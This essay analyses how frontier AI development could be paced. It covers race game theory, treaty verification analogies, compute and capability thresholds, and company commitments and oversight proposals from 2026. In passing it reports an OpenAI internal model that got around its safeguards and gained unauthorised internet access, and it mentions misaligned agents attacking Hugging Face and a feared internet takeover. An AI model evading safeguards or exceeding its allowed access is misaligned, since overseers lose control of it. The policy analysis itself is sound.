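Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop can do similar harm. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each fear the other may never be willing to stop, with news of a stop arriving late. In one example, disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, while news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive. The paper's formulas imply that if each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Above 17%,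 a willing firm does better to stop first if its rival seems set to keep racing, and at 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard, so they don't show how much trust AI companies need.

A decisive prize would probably make racing harder to escape, much as the first-mover advantages studied by Choi and colleagues lead firms to release early. The model can represent this by making each firm's progress hurt its rival more. If α rises to 0.8 and β to 0.6, joint growth is still 20% and the lower cutoff stays at 10%, but the upper cutoff doubles to 40%. At a hazard of 15%, the leader, three months ahead, now needs 42% confidence in the follower instead of 8%.

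In one illustration in *Racing to Ruin*, firms that split the market evenly regardless of capability stop by the time the hazard reaches 30% a year. If a firm a year ahead gets 73% of the market, they may continue until the hazard reaches 80%. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) likewise finds that high rewards for technological preeminence narrow the conditions under which rivals can avoid a race. These models don't include a capability that would let the first firm to reach it put its rival out of the contest. If there were one, the rival could no longer punish that firm by racing, so the threat that sustains pacing would lose its force shortly before a firm got there.

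The narrowest assumption is that a disaster costs only the firms' own future profits. Suppose it also cost other people ten times a firm's annual profit at the time. If that loss were included, racing at a 5% hazard would be worth 5 instead of 10, which is less than pacing, but the firm would still race because it does not bear that loss. The public would therefore want firms to pace at hazards below the 10% cutoff at which pacing starts to benefit the firms themselves.

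The firms sometimes prefer another form of cooperation to pacing. The September paper finds that, when their plans can depend on the whole history of the contest, both firms can earn more by taking turns, one racing into dangerous territory while the other waits, than by staying safe. This holds in part of the middle region, including the running example at a hazard of 12%.

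## Why agreements from slower fields are hard to copy

In the pacing model, firms hold back because each can see what the other is doing and respond before losing much. Several other fields have met these conditions for decades, sometimes between enemies. Their agreements worked best when there was something to count, someone able to check the count, little to gain quickly from cheating, and a way to limit the burden of compliance. AI has some of these features, but seldom in the same form.

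### What made earlier agreements work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not turning civil nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors measure material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under the rule cited in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect missing material in about the time a state would need to turn it into weapon components, which ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium.

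The IAEA's safeguards system has gaps. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states that year but concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. Another 61 had granted it the same wider access, but it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Iraq exploited this limit in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. Inspectors learned how large the secret programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

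The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by counting missiles. Each side's inspectors lived outside one of the other's factories and could examine large containers as they left. Both sides kept thousands of other warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have disarmed either one, and cheating would have brought an advantage only slowly. Complying also required little sacrifice, because both could still retaliate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No measurement of an AI model can yet show as objectively that it will do harm.

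The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments report how many tonnes they produce, import and export, and scientists check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that one banned gas, CFC-11, had been declining too slowly since about 2012. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The treaty survived years of undetected cheating because the makers of insulating foam who cheated saved some money on materials but gained no power over anyone. Compliance cost little because chemical companies could sell substitutes and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. A frontier AI developer could go on selling its existing models during a slowdown, but it has no safer substitute for its next model.

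The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set limits on recombinant DNA had no quantity to cap, so they sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched them to levels of containment, such as sealed cabinets or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976. Local committees checked compliance, and a laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its federal grants. The pause before the conference had lasted only months, so researchers lost little by it. Cheating could lead to an earlier discovery, but commercial rewards were years away. The first recombinant drug, human insulin, reached the market in 1982. Even so, a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it, and the breach became public only months later, in 1977. AI developers have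 no common funder that could punish violations by withdrawing grants.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators concluded that one company's mistake could close the whole industry, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and compare measures such as emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Chief executives see one another's grades, and the industry's mutual insurer charges poorly graded plants more. The government regulator can also shut a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty.

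The utilities could be this candid because most were local monopolies. They could pass many safety costs on to customers, and a plant that skimped on maintenance saved money without driving any other plant out of business. AI companies also fear one another's accidents, as Anthropic's prospectus shows, but they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see trade secrets that the rival could use.

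Aviation is a closer comparison, because aircraft makers do compete. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, investigators examine every serious crash, and both track accident rates per flight and per hour flown. American crews also report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. Manufacturers can afford to comply because a certificate opens markets around the world and they sell one design for decades.

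Competition can still corrupt aviation's safety system. Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX, and it told regulators too little about a flight-control system. The aircraft entered service in May 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people before regulators grounded it. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion and ended its advantage after less than two years. Aviation can tolerate late detection because the industry can learn from a crash and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same model, whereas nobody could shut down every copy of an AI model that had copied itself to unknown computers.

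The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is much weaker. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends on purpose, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. It has no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined the convention while building a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators drafted inspection rules in the 1990s, but the United States rejected them in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets.

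Most states seem to have kept to the convention anyway, probably because they saw little military use for such weapons. AI poses the same dual-use problem, since the same chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. But states see a great deal of use in AI, so an agreement on it would lack the convention's main advantage.

### How late detection can come

These cases differ most in how long cheating could go unnoticed before it paid. A repeated game makes the limit exact. Suppose two developers have agreed to slow down and each earns R a month while both comply. A developer that secretly races earns T, which is more than R. After k months its rival notices and races too, and from then on both earn P, which is less than R. A payoff one month away is worth δ times the same payoff today, where δ is below 1 because developers are impatient and the contest may end. The two choices are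 then worth

Complying: R/(1 − δ)

Cheating: [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ)

Complying is worth at least as much when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds with a delay of up to six months. If T is 20, the right-hand side rises to 0.89 and the agreement holds only with a delay of up to one month.

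| Monthly gain from cheating (T) | Longest delay, δ = 0.9 | Longest delay, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 28 months | 302 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 68 months |
| 20 | 1 month | 11 months |

The top row resembles the ozone treaty, in which cheating gains little and detection can take years. Patience helps in every row. A monthly δ of 0.9 makes a payoff one year away worth only 28% of the same payoff today, which is extreme for a company's ordinary business but less so for one that thinks the race may soon be over.

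Inspectors rarely find violations after a fixed delay. If they have a chance q of noticing cheating each month, the condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)]

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, an 11% monthly chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the payoff from cheating (T) is 5, but the chance has to be 94% when T is 20. Modest inspections can therefore protect an agreement only if a secret lead is worth little.

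Harsher punishment also lengthens the tolerable detection delay. If cheaters end up with −20 a month instead of 1, that delay grows from one month to eight at T = 20. But this works only while someone can still punish the cheater. Suppose a developer that races secretly for three months gains a lead nobody can reverse and earns 20 a month permanently. Cheating is then worth more than complying at any δ, whatever the threatened penalty, because nobody can impose it. Only detection within those three months can help. The IAEA's timing rule similarly ties detection to when a state could have a bomb.

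### Counting computation

The nearest AI equivalent to measuring plutonium in kilograms is counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a number that is roughly predictable. A rule can apply above a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, but there is no accepted threshold comparable to the quantity of uranium needed for one bomb. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a level above which training would be illegal, and these levels ranged from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

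A major advantage of a threshold is that it can apply before a model exists, because a developer has to assemble the chips first. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known chips are not doing forbidden work, that new chips go only to monitored buildings, and that nobody has a hidden stock of chips.

Methods for monitoring known chips borrow from nuclear inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous checks at declared data centres, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less data exchange, so a limit could block training but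 still let models answer users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the option of re-running part of a declared computation to check whether it gives the declared result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. States could start using the last three fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology for the others. If the six layers were independent and each had a 10% chance of exposing a violation in a given month, together they would have a 47% chance. That is more than enough for the game when T is 5, but far too low when T is 20.

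Hidden chips are the hardest problem. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with rough training times. The times assume each chip is equivalent to an Nvidia H100 and completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1 month | 3 days | Difficult to conceal |
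| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10 months | 1 month | Satellites usually detect its cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 10 months | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Except in the top row, the visibility column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the builders deliberately concealed them. Their 10 MW boundary also rests on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine images with electricity records and informants.

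Enough chips are unaccounted for to fill such sites. Researchers at Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. In principle, a million chips is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, although the missing chips probably belong to many different owners. Smuggling adds to the problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

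Suppose a developer uses a secret cluster of 100,000 chips to train a model with 10^26 operations in a month. INPO's visits every two years would come too late, and even a six-month delay would give the developer time for several runs. Inspectors would need to find the cluster while it was being built, or watch known clusters all the time.

### The same model for less computation

Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but a compute threshold becomes outdated because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. A tenfold fall takes about two years at the slow end of that range and less than seven months at the fast end. It moves a developer from the 10^26 column of the table to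 the 10^25 column, where a cluster of 10,000 chips can finish in one month instead of ten.

The thresholds may already be out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Two of the four proposed bans begin at 10^27, so they would not have stopped any of these models. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, remarked that outsiders often overestimate how much computation the company uses, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which should worry anyone who hopes to enforce a limit using outside estimates.

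*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed treaties, because trailing developers with unmonitored chips may soon be able to train dangerous models. One reply noted that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The disclosure also doesn't show that a small laboratory could repeat the work, because Anthropic has spent far more computation on experiments than on any final training run. But its methods could leak, and others would then not need to repeat the experiments.

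Running models is getting cheaper as well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. These are prices for using models, so they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and they do not measure how fast training needs decline. Falling prices matter for enforcement once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. If an agreement failed to prevent the training, enforcers would have to police very small sites.

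A developer can also move work from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it surveyed imposes duties related to inference, which means running a finished model. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

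Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but every cut would bring in smaller clusters that are harder to find. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some limits of this kind would be necessary for a restraint lasting more than a few months. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a state would struggle to recruit them all in secret. But people can develop ideas without a factory, and if AI systems can do the research themselves, inspectors will learn little from interviewing people.

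### Measuring capability instead

If computation is a poor stand-in for danger, an agreement could limit capability directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token (a word or part of one) as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

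Perplexity has the advantage of improving even when nobody has designed a test for a new ability. But OpenAI's figures suggest that a limit based on it might leave little time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Crossing that range would take eleven months at the old rate and seven weeks at the new one.

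Prediction error per token is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage with a total prediction error of 100. A model that divides it into 100 tokens has an error of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 130 has an error of 0.77, which looks much better. Measuring the error per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

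A larger fault is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss (a measure equivalent to log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

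Companies could also make a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. Auditors would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. A limit would also let better training methods accumulate unused, so progress could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the idea because a delay gives safety researchers time and later versions could close the loopholes.

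Indexes that combine many benchmarks cover both stages of training. The Epoch Capabilities Index works much like an IQ test, inferring each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such an index can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. The formula assumes that, on every benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other formulas can fit the data about as well but give different gaps between models. The scale is also a convention, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the units.

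This criticism is a bigger problem for a speed limit than for a ceiling. A rule that allowed seven points of progress a year would work only if every point meant the same thing, whereas a ban on models stronger than a named reference model requires only a reliable ranking. Even so, the ranking depends on which tests are used. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration came from a benchmark that gives models five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. A treaty could fix the list of tests, but developers would then train for them, and the best models would eventually get top scores.

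Another problem with all capability tests is that someone has to train the model before anyone can test it. If the result is above the limit, the developer can promise to delete the model, but Barnett doubts that it could prove to a rival state that no copy remains. Nuclear inspectors can at least weigh the material a state hands over. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

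Another approach is to measure how a company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share of its computation that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's total computation, a company with a 20% limit could be using 26%, almost a third more than agreed.

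Such a count depends on how "capabilities" is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds progress. A stricter rule that counted everything a company does would not reward it for moving chips to safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures on computation, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Embedded evaluators like those METR sent to Anthropic could check these figures. But a share of computation doesn't measure how productive that computation is, so a company whose methods became five times as efficient could cut its research share by four-fifths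 without slowing down.

### Where AI is easier to control

AI negotiators also have advantages that earlier negotiators lacked. Uranium deposits exist on every inhabited continent, but one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building and that, in the worst case, governments could halt production. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today because the work is too large and complex.

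Data centres also make monitoring easier, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large ones, and a site of 10 MW or more needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. One 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of such data centres between 335 and 1,325. Inspectors could visit all of them; for comparison, the IAEA already works in 190 states. There are even fewer leading developers, which makes it easier for each to watch the others and notice when a rival's researchers stop publishing or change jobs.

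These advantages make tracking new chips look easier than much of what nuclear inspectors do. They help less with chips already sold, and with methods that let a small cluster do the work of a large one. If tracking began now, the stock of hidden chips would at least stop growing, and its share of the world's computing power would shrink as chips wore out and monitored sites expanded. But better methods would make each hidden chip more useful. Cheaters would gain on the inspectors if methods improved faster than the hidden share shrank, and at the upper end of Barnett's range they would gain quickly.

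Governments must also want the inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would tolerate less burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority, though this might change as the dangers became more pressing. Secrecy adds to the burden. An inspector outside a missile factory could measure a container without learning how to build what was inside, but an inspector who checks a training run may see the code and data that give a developer its lead. Baker and colleagues therefore favour devices that would confirm a declared computation without revealing its contents. Until engineers build devices that rival states trust, each state will have to choose between exposing its secrets to inspectors and relying on checks that a determined cheater could evade.

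## Promises and agreements among companies

Until inspectors can check how fast companies are developing AI, restraint depends largely on the companies' promises. A company can usually withdraw a promise, but staff, customers and journalists may notice, and sometimes the company faces a legal penalty. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law also enforces a promise only as written, including any clause that releases the company from it.

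### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one less competitor just when the race was becoming dangerous. But the charter named no outside judge of whether a rival was close enough or careful enough, and OpenAI would have the most reason to find fault with a rival when that rival was about to win.

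Company safety frameworks set out which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. Some let a company do less depending on what its rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Under Google DeepMind's looser framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

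In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm's promise to go slowly as long as its rival does can keep both firms slow. This works because the rival loses something when the promise lapses. A careless developer loses little if OpenAI becomes less careful too, so the threat of OpenAI doing so is unlikely to change that developer's behaviour.

These clauses can let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. Suppose all developers have safeguards at level 10, and one then releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 4. OpenAI's rule would allow it to drop to level 5. The test of overall risk may not prevent this if each company considers only its own contribution. If the first careless release creates a 10% risk of disaster and each further one adds one percentage point, five more companies can each call their addition small while together raising the risk to 15%.

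Anthropic made the strictest promise and then weakened it. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged not to train models beyond a given level of capability until it had the safeguards for that level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, published in February 2026. According to Time magazine, it now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

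The argument is reasonable for a company that is behind, since its pause would barely slow progress at the frontier. But a promise that binds only the leader fails if nobody is sure who is leading, and at the end of 2025 nobody was sure whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. If all three had made Anthropic's promise, each could have honestly said that the condition did not apply to it.

### The September plan

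Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

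He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. Current models are useful to study, and he believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
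2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. The other two steps depend on other parties and have no speed limit or starting date in the plan.

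The heads of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Only Altman added a specific promise. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, the Associated Press reports in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

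These endorsements may still have helped, because in a stag hunt public statements can raise each developer's confidence in the others. But a developer that intends to keep racing also gains if its rivals believe it will slow down, so it has a reason to make the same statements. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favour.

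### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. An evaluator who sees only the final model cannot tell whether the company has a stronger one in training. That matters for pacing because a secret lead is what each company fears most from its rivals.

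Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires their presence and the government can impose heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

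Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company, and one who earns the same will probably depend on the industry's own backers. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

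METR's stay at Anthropic, described earlier, supports both sides. METR's staff saw internal data that no outsider could have obtained, but Anthropic decided how much of it the public could read. Even an honest evaluator may therefore be unable to prove to a rival that the company is keeping its word.

Some of these weaknesses have known remedies. A levy on all developers could pay for the evaluators, and a law could guarantee their access. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a developer they had assessed, just as senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. But legal powers are not enough by themselves, since government examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

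### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

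| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that build and run the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal check | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
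| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems are fixed |

Banks use a similar arrangement. As described earlier, OpenAI's executives dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring. With these layers in place, an auditor and a board committee might also have heard about the problem, and executives facing a deadline would have found it harder to ignore.

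However, the four layers concern whether a company's controls work, not how fast it develops new models, so a company could satisfy all of them without slowing down. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The final layer is a committee of the company's own board, and rivals have no right to see an auditor's report, even if the auditor finds a fault.

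Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text, barely a page long, mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use these meetings to discuss pacing if competition law allows it.

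### A leaked bill and a 14-day wait

Amodei had already wanted legislation. In June he argued that the government should be able to stop the release of dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more limited. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

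Officials would find it difficult to meet the requirement to show imminent risk. No test yet shows objectively that a model will do great harm, so they would probably have to argue from indirect evidence against a company that knows its model far better than they do. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

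On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must test the models and submit to audits.
- They must admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law must allow for pacing the frontier as a whole.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO now writes that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This answers part of the criticism of the October draft.

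The speed limit, the most original of the five, would make a developer that trains a frontier-advancing model wait before using it for research on more capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer.

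A 14-day wait before using a new model for research hardly slows a company at present, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back about three days, and a 90-day wait about 18. The wait would matter much more if AI could build its own successor in days. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

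Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promised 14-day wait hopelessly small. He had already compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. He assumes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach the level he fears. Even on that assumption, which he calls optimistic, six 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he makes another conditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which Anthropic itself would judge.

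Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The stated reason was mainly "to improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's delay in September, by contrast, came after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved a finished model that month.

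Six weeks is a long delay among American rivals, because at the end of 2025 it would have covered most of the gap between Google and OpenAI. It is only about a fifth of the average American lead over China, which is seven months. Amodei sees that lead as the limit on any slowdown by democracies alone, since Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. This suggests that American companies could slow down together for some months before reaching that limit, while a company that slowed down alone would lose its place.

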